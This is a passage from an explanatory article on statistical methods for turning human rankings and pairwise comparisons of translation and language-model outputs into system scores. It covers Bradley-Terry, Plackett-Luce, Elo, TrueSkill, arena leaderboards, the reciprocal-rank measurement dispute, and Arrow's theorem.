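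The saving also depends on whether people can keep five outputs in mind. Bojar and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. When they left out comparisons with human reference translations, kappa was reasonably high only for sentences of up to about ten words, and the median sentence had twenty. They recommend ranking fewer outputs at a time or splitting long sentences.

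Annotators can still disagree when they compare only two outputs. Bojar and colleagues had six people compare two Czech systems directly on 63 sentences. The annotators preferred one system 125 times and the other 118 times, called both wrong 110 times, and called both fine 25 times. All six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. Two of the annotators were the systems' main authors, and each slightly preferred his own system even though the comparison was blind.

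### Win share and Expected Wins

The simplest pairwise score is the share of comparisons that a system won. It needs a rule for ties, and for several years WMT counted a tie as a win for both sides. Under that rule, CU-Bojar, another Charles University system, scored 65.6% in 2010 and the commercial PC Translator scored 62.1%. Counting only outright wins reversed the order, with 45.0% for CU-Bojar and 49.4% for PC Translator, because CU-Bojar tied about a fifth of its comparisons and PC Translator about an eighth.

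Bojar and colleagues recommended ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. Applied to the published percentages, this formula gives both systems about 57%, which seems right. They were concerned that similar systems, which often tie, would raise each other's scores if ties counted. WMT used their formula for its official ranking in 2012.

A system's win share also depends on its opponents. Suppose a system wins 20% of its comparisons with a strong rival and 80% with a weak one. If it meets the strong rival 30 times and the weak one 10 times, it wins 14 of 40, or 35%. With the numbers of meetings reversed it wins 26 of 40, or 65%. Expected Wins removes this effect by calculating the win share against each opponent separately and then averaging:

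Expected Wins of i = the average, over all opponents j, of wins(i over j) / [wins(i over j) + wins(j over i)].

The system in the example scores 50% either way, which is its chance of beating an opponent picked uniformly at random. In the nine rankings, every pair meets nine times, so win share and Expected Wins both equal the win rate calculated from mean rank.

Adam Lopez raised the objection about opponents in 2012 and proposed choosing the order of systems that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. Koehn tested win share, Expected Wins and Lopez's method on simulated contests in which he knew the true order. He gave each of 15 systems an average quality, drew the quality of each translation at random around it, and ranked random sets of five. With 10,000 pairwise results, win share put 13.2% of system pairs in the wrong order, Expected Wins 13.1% and Lopez's method 17.6%. With 50,000,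 win share and Expected Wins both got 6.4% wrong.

Random selection gave all systems similar opponents in this simulation, so it hardly mattered which ones a system faced. The simulation also had no ties and no separate noise from annotators. And since each system had one true average quality, the simulation couldn't test how the methods handle real circular preferences.

### The Bradley-Terry model

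The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength θ and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj).

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning. An advantage of 1 in strength raises it to 73%, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 88%. Only differences in strength affect these probabilities, so evaluators usually fix the average strength at 0.

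An evaluator fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The probability of all the results, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the individual wins. If i beat j five times and lost four, that pair contributes P(i beats j)⁵ × P(j beats i)⁴. When the likelihood is at its maximum, each system's expected number of wins under the fitted model equals its actual number.

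A computer can find the maximum in a few lines. Write s for e^θ, often called a system's worth, and start with s = 1 for every system. Then replace each worth by

wins of i / [sum over opponents j of n(i, j) / (s_i + s_j)],

where n(i, j) is the number of times i and j met. Rescale the worths and repeat until they stop changing. For the nine rankings, the first round gives 1.33 for B, 1.11 for C, 0.89 for A and 0.67 for D. The final worths are 1.70, 1.19, 0.84 and 0.59, and the strengths, which are their logarithms, are 0.53, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.53.

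The fitted strengths add a scale to Borda's order of B, C, A, D, but they can't change that order, because every pair met nine times. A system's expected wins under the model are nine times the sum of its chances against the other three. Adding its 50% chance against itself raises every system's sum by the same amount, and each system is then compared with the same four strengths. A sum is therefore larger only if the system's own strength is higher, so the system with more wins always gets the higher strength.

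The scale makes predictions for every pair, which the evaluator can compare with the results.

| Pair | Wins and losses | Observed share | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 5–4 | 56% | 67% |
| B against C | 6–3 | 67% | 59% |
| B against D | 7–2 | 78% | 74% |
| C against A | 5–4 | 56% | 59% |
| C against D | 7–2 | 78% | 67% |
| A against D | 4–5 | 44% | 59% |

The model gives A a 59% chance against D, although D won five of their nine meetings. A lost to all three rivals by the same narrow margin, which a single strength for A can't reproduce if the rivals differ in strength. If B is stronger than D, for example, A should win more often against D than against B, but A won four of nine against each. With only nine results per pair, such gaps could easily be chance. But if 900 annotators gave the same rankings in the same proportions, the fitted strengths would not change, and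 A's predicted chance against D would still be 59%.

### Plackett-Luce and the probability of a whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model uses the same worths to model complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance of picking an output is its worth divided by the total worth of the outputs still available.

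Suppose A, B, C and D have worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The annotator picks A first with probability 4/10, then B from the remaining three with probability 3/6, and then C rather than D with probability 2/3. The order A, B, C, D therefore has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has probability 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7 = 0.0095. If all 24 orders were equally likely, each would have probability 0.042.

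Given the same strengths, Plackett-Luce gives the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley-Terry, so A ranks above D with probability 4/5. The fitted strengths can still differ, because Plackett-Luce treats a ranking of four outputs as three successive choices, while Bradley-Terry treats it as six separate pairwise comparisons.

Fitting Plackett-Luce to the nine rankings, with worths scaled to add up to 1, gives B 0.446, C 0.301, D 0.128 and A 0.124. D is now very slightly ahead of A. D came last four times, each time losing the final choice to C, a strong system. A came last five times, and in three of those rankings it lost the final choice to D. The gap is far too small to say that D is better, but the example shows that fitting whole rankings can change the order that their pairs give.

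Plackett-Luce also fits these rankings poorly. B's worth gives it a 45% chance of coming first in any ranking, but B came second in all nine. The model cannot represent a system that everyone ranks highly but never first.

### When some systems never meet

On complete rankings, a Bradley-Terry fit puts systems in the same order as Borda but takes much more computation. It becomes useful when some systems are rarely or never compared with each other. Suppose a strong system S beats a weak system W in 90 of 100 comparisons. X has been compared only with S and won 40 of 100, while Y has been compared only with W and won 60 of 100. Win share ranks Y above X, at 60% against 40%. Expected Wins does too, because it can average only over the opponents each system has faced.

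The Bradley-Terry model combines these results to estimate how X would do against Y. The odds are 9 to 1 for S against W, 1.5 to 1 for S against X, and 1.5 to 1 for Y against W. X therefore has odds of 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 against Y, or an 80% chance of winning. This is the more sensible conclusion, but nobody has compared X with Y, so it relies on the model's assumption that each system has a single strength against all opponents. If X does well only against systems like S, the 80% could be badly wrong.

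Hopkins and May (2013) report in *Models of Translation Competitions* that WMT had included human reference translations among the ranked outputs. Annotators nearly always preferred the references, so frequent comparison with them lowered a system's share of wins. The organisers left the references out in 2012. Hopkins and May call this draconian and think the model should instead account for differences in opponents' strength.

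The method needs enough comparisons linking the systems. If no system in one group has been compared with any system in another, the data can't be used to estimate the groups' relative strength. If one system has won every comparison, no finite strength fits best, because raising its strength always makes the results more probable. To handle this, evaluators usually add a mild assumption that extreme strengths are unlikely.

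### Elo and TrueSkill

Elo ratings use the same curve as Bradley-Terry on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning, so a difference of 1 in Bradley-Terry strength is about 174 Elo points. With the average set at 1,000, the nine rankings would give B 1,092, C 1,030, A 970 and D 908.

Elo differs in how it estimates the ratings. It takes the results one at a time, and after each comparison the new rating is

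old rating + K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the chance of winning that the ratings implied beforehand, and K sets the size of the steps. A surprising win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one.

This makes the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose two systems start at 1,000 with K = 32, and each wins once. After the first comparison, the winner has 1,016 and the loser 984. When the loser then wins, it gains about 17.5 points rather than 16 because it was rated lower, so it finishes at about 1,001.5 and the other system at 998.5. Favoring the most recent winner is reasonable in chess, where players improve and decline and recent games are better evidence of their current strength, but a fixed language model doesn't change between votes.

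*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir et al., 2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and shuffled the order of the comparisons. The ratings were stable when the better model won 60% of the time, but when its chance of winning was close to 50%, a single order could rate the worse model higher, and a large K made this more likely. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffled orders removed most of the instability.

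Averaging ratings over many match orders can still rank models wrongly. In another simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With a step size of K = 1, the average over 100 orders put C ahead of B, at 1,361 to 1,343, probably because the ratings moved too slowly to account for B's harder opponent. With K = 16, B was ahead by 8 points. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once, so it doesn't need a step size or a match order.

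TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching players in online games, also updates its estimates after each result. It tracks each system's estimated skill and the uncertainty about it. The skill estimate changes quickly for a new system and more slowly as results accumulate. Evaluation organisers can also use the uncertainty to collect more comparisons between systems that are still hard to separate.

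### How WMT chose between methods

By 2012, WMT had too many ranking formulas. That year's report gave five different rankings of the English-to-German systems and, as Hopkins and May complain, no guidance on which one to trust. There were equally intuitive arguments for and against each formula.

Hopkins and May also doubted that the order of systems was the right thing to compare. In their example, one system is terrific and three others are almost equal. Shuffling the three is a trivial mistake, while ranking one of them above the terrific system is a serious one. A standard rank correlation can still give the ranking with the serious mistake a higher score, because that ranking moves fewer systems and ranks don't show how large the gaps between systems are.

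They proposed to judge each method by its predictions, so that data could settle a dispute that had rested on intuition. An evaluator fits a model to some of the comparisons, then uses it to assign probabilities to the three possible results of each remaining comparison: a win for one system, a win for the other, or a tie. The measure is perplexity, which is 3 for a model that assigns equal probability to all three results and approaches 1 as the model assigns more probability to the results that occurred.

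Researchers adapted TrueSkill to WMT's rankings in 2014, and it predicted annotators' choices better than the other models in the comparison, including Expected Wins. WMT was using it by 2015. The series of formulas ended in 2017 because the organisers began asking annotators to rate outputs directly instead of ranking them.

TrueSkill remained in use elsewhere. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) used it to score three English translations of Chinese news from 2,225 rankings, which gave 6,675 pairwise judgements. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 0.74 higher than Microsoft's system, a result Läubli and colleagues later discussed. On sentences that had been translated into Chinese from English, Microsoft's system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not statistically significant. To turn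 a gap of 0.74 into a chance of winning, a reader needs to know how much random variation TrueSkill assumes in each comparison.

The choice of method can also affect research that uses the scores. *CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic measures of grammar correction against human rankings that earlier researchers had scored with both Expected Wins and TrueSkill. On a standard test set, the rank correlation between one measure, GLEU, and the human order was 0.467 under Expected Wins and 0.555 under TrueSkill. Rank correlation uses only the order of the systems, so the two methods must have ordered them differently.

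### Arenas

Public arenas produce the kind of uneven data for which fitted models are useful. Many pairs are never compared because new models keep arriving and old ones leave. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) analysed Chatbot Arena data with 244,978 comparisons between 57 models. One model appeared in 30,416 comparisons and another in only 954.

Chatbot Arena began with Elo and switched to a Bradley-Terry fit in late 2023. It kept an Elo-like scale, which is probably why people still call its scores Elo ratings. Bradley-Terry is still a common choice for new arenas in 2026, but their scales are not always comparable. Wang and Deng report scores as 1,000 + 400θ, so a 400-point lead on their leaderboard means a 73% chance of winning, compared with 91% on Elo's scale.

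Daynauth and colleagues compared four methods on the Arena votes: Bradley-Terry, Elo, Glicko (a version of Elo that tracks uncertainty) and a Markov chain, in which imaginary voters move from model to model, usually towards the winner. They also used a smaller set of human comparisons, called SLAM, in which 11 models each appeared about 500 times.

One test checked whether the final ranking kept the order A, B, C when a majority preferred model A to B and B to C. The other tested how well the methods predicted comparisons they had not seen, scored by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

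| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On both the Arena and SLAM data, Bradley-Terry most often ranked pairs of models in the order the majority preferred, but Elo predicted new Arena votes better. Daynauth and colleagues think Bradley-Terry overestimated models with very lopsided records, such as one with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. On the balanced SLAM data, the four methods predicted almost equally well, and each had a rank correlation of at least 0.91 with win rate. On the Arena data, these correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.93.

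*DashArena* supports the same point with the opposite case. Its leaderboard compares seven language models and a set of human-made dashboards on 120 tasks. Of the 3,360 possible comparisons, 3,325 were usable. With nearly every pair compared on every task, Wang and Deng found the leaderboard stable whether they used Bradley-Terry, average win rate or the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces Bradley-Terry's curve with one based on the normal distribution. The judge was a language model, but the arithmetic would work the same way with human judges.

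Some arenas have visitors rank several outputs instead of choosing between two. K-Sort Arena, a platform for image and video generators presented in 2025, does this because people can take in several pictures at a glance, which its developers argue they can't do with several long texts. It updates its scores much as TrueSkill does and picks models whose comparison should be informative. Its developers report that the scores settled 16.3 times faster than with Elo. Ranking can explain only part of this speedup, since a ranking of four outputs contains only six pairwise results, and those are not independent. The rest presumably comes from the updating method and the choice of opponents, which an arena that compares only pairs could also adopt.

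All these models normally assume that every annotator's choice is equally informative. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each judge k a sensitivity γ_k and makes the chance that i beats j depend on γ_k × (θ_i − θ_j). A judge with a γ_k near 0 chooses almost at random, and the fit gives that judge's answers little weight. In simulations with unequal judges, the 95% confidence intervals from plain Bradley-Terry contained the true strengths less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. Xu and colleagues designed the framework for language models as judges, but human annotators also differ in how well they notice differences. In the experiment by Toral and colleagues, agreement (kappa) was 0.254 between the two professional translators and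 0.130 among the three other annotators.

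## Whether the scores can be averaged and what they leave out

Reciprocal rank, mean rank and Borda points all average numbers that the evaluator assigned to places in a ranking. Some researchers think this is a mistake whatever the numbers are. They argue that ranks are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances, and that a mean requires an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts. If they are right, a mean of ranks or of reciprocal ranks has no fixed meaning.

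An ordinal judgement can be recorded equally well by any set of numbers in the same order. Measurement theorists therefore call a statement about the data meaningful only if relabelling the ranks in this way can't change whether it is true. In the nine rankings, "A has a better average than B" fails this test because it is true if the places earn 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 points and false if they earn 3, 2, 1 and 0. Comparisons of medians pass. B's median rank is 2, C's and D's are 3, and A's is 4, and relabelling the places can't change that order. But the median can't separate C from D, although seven of the nine annotators preferred C to D.

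These rules come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 set out which statistics suit which kind of scale. Statisticians have never agreed on them. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* describes almost fifty years of considerable controversy.

Borda points can be averaged because they count the rivals that an output beat. The average can't be read as an amount of quality, though, because ranks are ordinal and don't show how much better one output is than another. Reciprocal ranks don't count anything in the annotators' rankings, so averaging them needs a different justification.

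### The dispute over reciprocal rank in search

Search researchers have argued about such a defence for years. *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) puts mean reciprocal rank at the top of its list of mistakes. Fuhr gives an example in which the system with the worse average rank has the better mean reciprocal rank, but his main complaint is about the spacing between scores. Moving the first relevant document from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the score by half a point, and so does moving it from rank 2 out of the list entirely. He concludes that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale and that its mean can't be computed.

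As a remedy, Fuhr proposes averaging the ranks of the first relevant documents. This can be justified in search because a rank there measures the reader's effort. The ranks annotators give to model outputs don't measure effort, so the same reasoning doesn't justify averaging them.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defends reciprocal rank and quotes Tetsuya Sakai's 2020 reply to Fuhr, in which Sakai asked why a user couldn't care equally about those two half-point losses. Moffat's own argument uses professors' pay. Academic grades are ordinal, so there is no average professor, but if the four grades earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, a university can calculate its average salary.

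Moffat then imagines a search company whose market research finds that users would pay 1 cent for a results page if the first relevant document is at the top, half a cent if it is second, a third of a cent if it is third, and so on. For those users, mean reciprocal rank is the average revenue per query in cents. Moffat concludes that anyone who rejects reciprocal rank has to argue about what users find useful, because uneven spacing between the scores is not an objection by itself.

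In 2021, Marco Ferrante, Nicola Ferro and Fuhr proposed repairing such measures by spacing their possible values evenly. For lists of three documents, reciprocal rank can be 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, and the repair changes these to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Moffat objects that the repaired score measures something else. It is equivalent to using the rank of the first relevant document, and he doubts that users care as much about a move from rank 99 to rank 100 as about one from rank 1 to rank 2. With four ranked outputs, the same repair would turn reciprocal weights into Borda weights.

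In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) replied that Moffat misunderstands interval scales. In the theory they follow, numbers measure a property only if relations between the numbers match relations between the things. For example, people can lay two rods side by side to compare their lengths, or join them end to end, and numbers for length must agree with both operations. On an interval scale, the numbers must agree with comparisons of differences. Ferrante and colleagues also hold that the things themselves must be equally spaced.

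*Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (Moffat, 2023) reports that the organisers of a 2023 European search conference circulated guidelines to reviewers on this question. The guidelines said that averaging requires an interval scale and that reciprocal rank is difficult to interpret as one. Moffat also put his salary example to Ferro. By Moffat's account, Ferro answered that if the four salaries are the only possible ones, averaging them is inappropriate because they aren't evenly spaced.

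That answer is very hard to accept. A payroll office can average those salaries, even though nobody earns $800, because a dollar is the same amount at every grade. Moffat compares an average to the balance point of a beam, which exists wherever the weights sit. Moffat seems to me clearly right about spacing.

Ferrante and colleagues are also right that differences between the numbers have to match differences in what they measure, and Moffat similarly requires an outside reason for every number. He admits that another set of numbers could produce another winner, but he doesn't count this against averaging because each set measures a different thing.

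Averaging scores derived from rankings therefore requires a reason from outside the rankings to think that the gaps between scores reflect gaps in quality. The rankings can't provide one because annotators judge only which output is better, not whether the gap between two outputs is larger than the gap between two others. An evaluator could look for evidence elsewhere, for example by timing how long editors take to correct translations that annotators had ranked first, second, third and fourth. Evaluators who report average reciprocal ranks usually don't provide such evidence.

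### The value of a place and the quality of an output

A reciprocal-rank score can describe what a system's places were worth to someone, or it can estimate how good the system's outputs are. The objection doesn't affect the first use, provided that someone really values the places in proportion to their reciprocal ranks. For example, if a client ranks four logos and pays their makers $100, $50, $33.33 and $25 by place, a maker's reciprocal-rank score times $100 equals that maker's average earnings per ranking, whether or not the first logo is twice as good as the second.

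An estimate of quality depends on how far apart the outputs are, which the ranking doesn't show. The evaluator can supply these distances only by assuming how quality varies among outputs, and a common assumption is that it follows a normal distribution. If four outputs are random draws from that distribution, the best of the four will on average lie 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the next 0.30 above, the third 0.30 below and the worst 1.03 below. Statisticians call these numbers expected normal scores, and an evaluator can use them as weights. The gaps between neighbours are about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73. The outer gaps are larger because very good and very bad outputs are rarer than middling ones.

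The expected gaps differ for other distributions. If quality is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the expected gaps are equal, which gives Borda weights. In an exponential distribution, most outputs lie near the bottom and a few are far better. This table shows what share of the distance between the best and the worst of four outputs falls into each gap.

| Weights | 1st to 2nd | 2nd to 3rd | 3rd to 4th |
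|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (even spread) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Expected normal scores | 36% | 29% | 36% |
| Exponential distribution | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Reciprocal rank | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Even an exponential distribution makes the top gap only three times the bottom one, compared with six times under reciprocal rank. To match the reciprocal weights closely, quality would need an even longer tail, such as that of the Pareto distribution economists use for large incomes, with an exponent of about 2.6. Such a tail is conceivable for jokes or advertising slogans, where one in a hundred might be worth more than all the rest. For translations, the long tail seems to be at the wrong end, since most are adequate and the extreme cases are blunders.

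On the nine rankings, expected normal scores give B 0.30, C 0.15, A −0.11 and D −0.33, the same order as Borda. With weights from the exponential distribution, B and C tie at 0.455 on a scale from 0 to 1, and A is just behind at 0.444. Reciprocal rank puts A first because even more of its score range lies between the top ranks.

Expected normal scores are calculated as if the four outputs were draws from the same distribution, but evaluators compare systems because some are probably better than others. The scores are also averages over many sets of four, so the gaps between outputs in any one set may be very different from the gaps between the scores.

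### Lost margins and lost levels

A ranking doesn't record margins, so a system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice. Suppose system X beats system Y on seven of ten prompts, each time with an answer worth 80 points against Y's 78. On the other three prompts, X's answers are worth 10 points against Y's 75. X wins 70% of the comparisons, but its average quality is 59 and Y's is 77.1. With only two systems, every positional rule ranks X first, and so does the Bradley-Terry model, because they use only the seven wins and three losses.

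The scores also leave out how good the answers are in absolute terms. Suppose one prompt asks how long to boil an egg, and all four answers are excellent. Another asks how to treat a child's burn, and all four answers would make the injury worse. An annotator who has to rank both sets without ties will put one harmful answer first, and the system that wrote it will earn a full point, the same as the system with the best advice on eggs. Fitted strengths have the same problem, because they too only measure systems relative to each other.

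A system's reciprocal-rank score can therefore rise while its outputs get worse. If its answers fall from 70 points to 60 while three rivals fall from about 80 to 50, it moves from last place to first and its score rises from 0.25 to 1. The score can also rise when the rivals don't change. Suppose the rivals' answers are always worth 80, 60 and 50 points. A system whose answers are always worth 70 comes second every time and scores 0.5. After an update, half its answers are worth 95 and half are worth 10, so it comes first half the time and last half the time. Its average quality drops from 70 to 52.5, but its reciprocal-rank score rises to 0.625. Mean rank does worsen in this second case, from 2 to 2.5.

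An evaluator who wants to say that a model has improved or is safe enough to release needs some judgement against a fixed standard.

### Averages of direct ratings

Direct ratings keep both levels and margins, at least in principle, but averaging them also requires assumptions. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) examines those assumptions using the economic theory of choice under risk. It compares a text generator to a lottery in which each user draws one output. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet four consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, called a utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Averaging an annotator's ratings makes sense if the ratings are that annotator's utilities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add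 that no similar theorem justifies averaging rankings.

Ratings from 1 to 5 may fail this test because the steps between them are unequal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaging can reverse a preference even when the steps are equal, because an annotator has to round. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 5 and the annotator rounds up. If every output from one system has a quality of 2.9, its average rating is 3. If half of a second system's outputs have a quality of 2.1 and half 3.1, they are rated 3 and 4. The second system's average rating is then 3.5, higher than the first's, although its average quality is only 2.6.

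Such a reversal requires the true difference to be less than one point, which is common when a new system improves only slightly on an old one, and the outputs to bunch on particular sides of the cut-off points. If both systems' outputs are spread widely across the scale, rounding adds about half a point to each, and the effect nearly cancels when they are compared, so I suspect large reversals are rare. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, which removes most of the rounding but not necessarily the unequal steps.

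One of the four consistency conditions is that mixing two systems with the same third system shouldn't change which of the two a person prefers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give a counterexample in which a company prefers one of two chatbots. If each gains a small chance of producing offensive text, the company may be unable to use either, and its preference disappears. Neither average ratings nor pairwise wins can represent this kind of veto.

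Annotators also use scales differently. One may score every output between 0 and 10, and another between 90 and 100. If each annotator rates outputs from every system equally often, a generous annotator raises every system's average by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. It is harder to deal with annotators who spread their scores more widely than others. Suppose two annotators each score X 2 points above Y, and a third scores Y 30 points above X. Y's average is then nearly 9 points higher. The third annotator may have noticed a serious error in X or may simply use more of the scale, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

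Rankings give every annotator equal weight, so X wins by two to one. That is safer if annotators use different ranges only out of habit, but it loses the dissenting annotator's warning if X did contain a serious error. Standardising each annotator's ratings is a compromise that assumes annotators differ only in their average and spread. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that standardising doesn't correct unequal steps within one annotator's scale.

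Craig Boutilier proved that utilities from different people can be averaged if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same two numbers. In translation, an evaluator might come close to meeting this condition by showing annotators a correct reference and a deliberately bad translation. For stories or conversation, too many outputs are good for any one of them to mark the top of the scale.

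### Asking about the systems themselves

For such open-ended tasks, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose not scoring individual outputs. In their method, system-level probabilistic assessment, an annotator reads several outputs from each system and then estimates the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. The evaluator averages the answers and tests whether the result differs from 50%. Annotators can decide how much a disastrous output should count, which neither the average rating nor the win share allows.

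Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried it on stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, which are, from smallest to largest, ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety crowd workers each read stories for five prompts, rated them from 1 to 5, and gave probabilities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, and to prefer the human writer to ada. They expected no preference between the human writer and davinci. In this table, † marks a result that is significant at the 10% level or better after correction for multiple tests.

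| Comparison | Expected | Average chance that the first is better | Average rating of first minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and human | human better | 42.0%† | −0.822† |
| babbage and ada | babbage better | 68.8%† | +0.644† |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 63.0%† | +0.322 |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | 57.5%† | +0.244 |
| human and davinci | no difference | 54.4% | −0.389† |

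The probabilities matched all five expectations and the ratings matched two. The average ratings did put the four models in the expected order, but two of the gaps weren't statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a lack of data can't explain this, because their tests had almost complete power to detect differences of the observed size. This is puzzling, because tests with that much power should normally have found those differences significant.

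The fifth expectation is also weaker than the others. It rests on earlier work in which people couldn't tell davinci's writing from a human's. People who can't tell which story a machine wrote may still prefer one, so the higher ratings for davinci aren't necessarily a mistake. Without that pair, the new method still leads, with four out of four against two out of four, but this is limited evidence from one set of models.

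A result of 70% depends partly on how many examples the annotators saw. A second experiment compared pictures that the image generator DALL-E made from normal prompts with pictures it made from prompts whose words were scrambled. Annotators generally became more certain as they saw more examples, though they were surprisingly certain after only one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing at least four. They also consider probabilities inherently comparable across annotators. That seems optimistic to me, because one person may answer 60% and another 95% on the same evidence, and the second then has more influence on the average.

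They acknowledge that the method measures how likely a preference is, not how strong it is, so it doesn't restore the margins. It also needs many different annotators, some of whom may not understand probability. The evaluator can check this by asking each annotator for the chance that X is better and the chance that Y is better, and excluding anyone whose answers add up to more than 110%.

### When comparisons beat ratings

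Ratings may contain more error than comparisons, even when they contain more information. Nihar Shah and colleagues examined this trade-off in a 2014 paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* In their experiments with crowd workers, pairwise comparisons were usually faster and less noisy per judgement than numerical scores, but each comparison generally gave less information. In their theoretical results, which assume models such as Bradley-Terry, the better choice depends on how much noisier the scores are.

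Suppose, as a simple case, that annotators perceive each output's quality with a normally distributed error, and that two systems are nearly equal in quality. If the error is equally large in both tasks, one comparison gives 2/π, or 64%, as much information about the difference between the systems as a pair of ratings, so it takes about 157 comparisons to match 100 pairs of ratings. Comparisons are more efficient if the standard deviation of the error is more than about 1.25 times as large in ratings as in comparisons.

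Comparisons are much less informative when one system is clearly better. If it wins 84% of the time, a comparison gives 44% as much information as a pair of ratings with equal error, and if it wins 98% of the time, only 13%. Another win adds little, whereas ratings can still show whether the gap is 20 points or 60. These percentages depend on the disputed assumption that ratings lie on an interval scale.

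In 2018, Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah showed in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that keeping only the order of each annotator's ratings can waste information, even when annotators' scales are distorted in unknown ways. Suppose there are two outputs, and two annotators each rate a different one between 0 and 1. Neither annotator has rated both outputs, so a method based on rankings can only guess, and it picks the better output half the time. Wang and Shah's method picks the output with the higher rating with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the difference between the two ratings.

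Suppose a harsh annotator would give the better output 0.2 and the worse one 0.1, while a generous annotator would give them 0.9 and 0.8. If the harsh annotator rates the better output and the generous one rates the worse, the ratings are 0.2 and 0.8, and the method picks the better output with probability 0.2. If they swap, the ratings are 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability is 0.9. When a coin toss decides who rates which output, the average probability is 0.55, slightly better than guessing. Always choosing the higher-rated output would be right only half the time.

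The method beats guessing for any two scales, however distorted, as long as the evaluator assigns the outputs at random and each annotator would rate the better output higher. The advantage over guessing is a quarter of the sum of the two annotators' gaps, where a gap is the difference between the scores an annotator would give the two outputs (here 0.1 for each annotator), so it is very small when the outputs are similar.

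## How scores change when systems are added or removed

An evaluator who has scored four systems may later have to drop one that its developer withdrew or add one that has just come out. One would expect the other systems to stay in the same order. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whether A scores above B should depend only on how annotators ordered A and B, not on where they put C.

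The condition concerns the order of the systems, not the level of their scores. Every existing system's win rate may fall when a strong rival joins, but the condition still holds if their order stays the same.

It isn't obvious that a scoring method should always meet the condition. If annotators have rarely compared A with B, the results of each against C are evidence about which of the two is better. The Bradley-Terry model relies on such evidence when two systems were never compared directly, but a method that strictly met the condition couldn't use it. The condition is more attractive when every annotator has compared every pair, as in the nine rankings.

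### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that voting rules can't combine this condition with some other modest ones. He considered rules that turn any collection of individual rankings, of three or more candidates, into one overall ranking. No such rule can guarantee all of the following:

- If everybody ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the result.
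- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters ordered A and B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates the theorem for machine-learning benchmarks, with models as the candidates and tasks as the voters. The theorem also applies to annotators who rank systems. Reciprocal rank and Borda points meet the first two conditions, so each must break the third for some set of rankings.

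Arrow's theorem applies to reciprocal rank, even though it produces decimal scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines an ordinal rule as one that uses only which model beats which, not by how much. Reciprocal rank is ordinal in this sense because the evaluator calculates every point from the models' places. A rule that averages ratings is cardinal, so Arrow's theorem doesn't cover it.

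The theorem also doesn't show how often reversals happen or how large they are, and they may never occur in a particular data set. If system A has a better chance than system B against each possible rival, and usually beats B directly, then with enough complete rankings Borda will place A above B whichever rivals are included. Reversals happen only by chance in a small sample or when a system does well against some rivals and badly against others.

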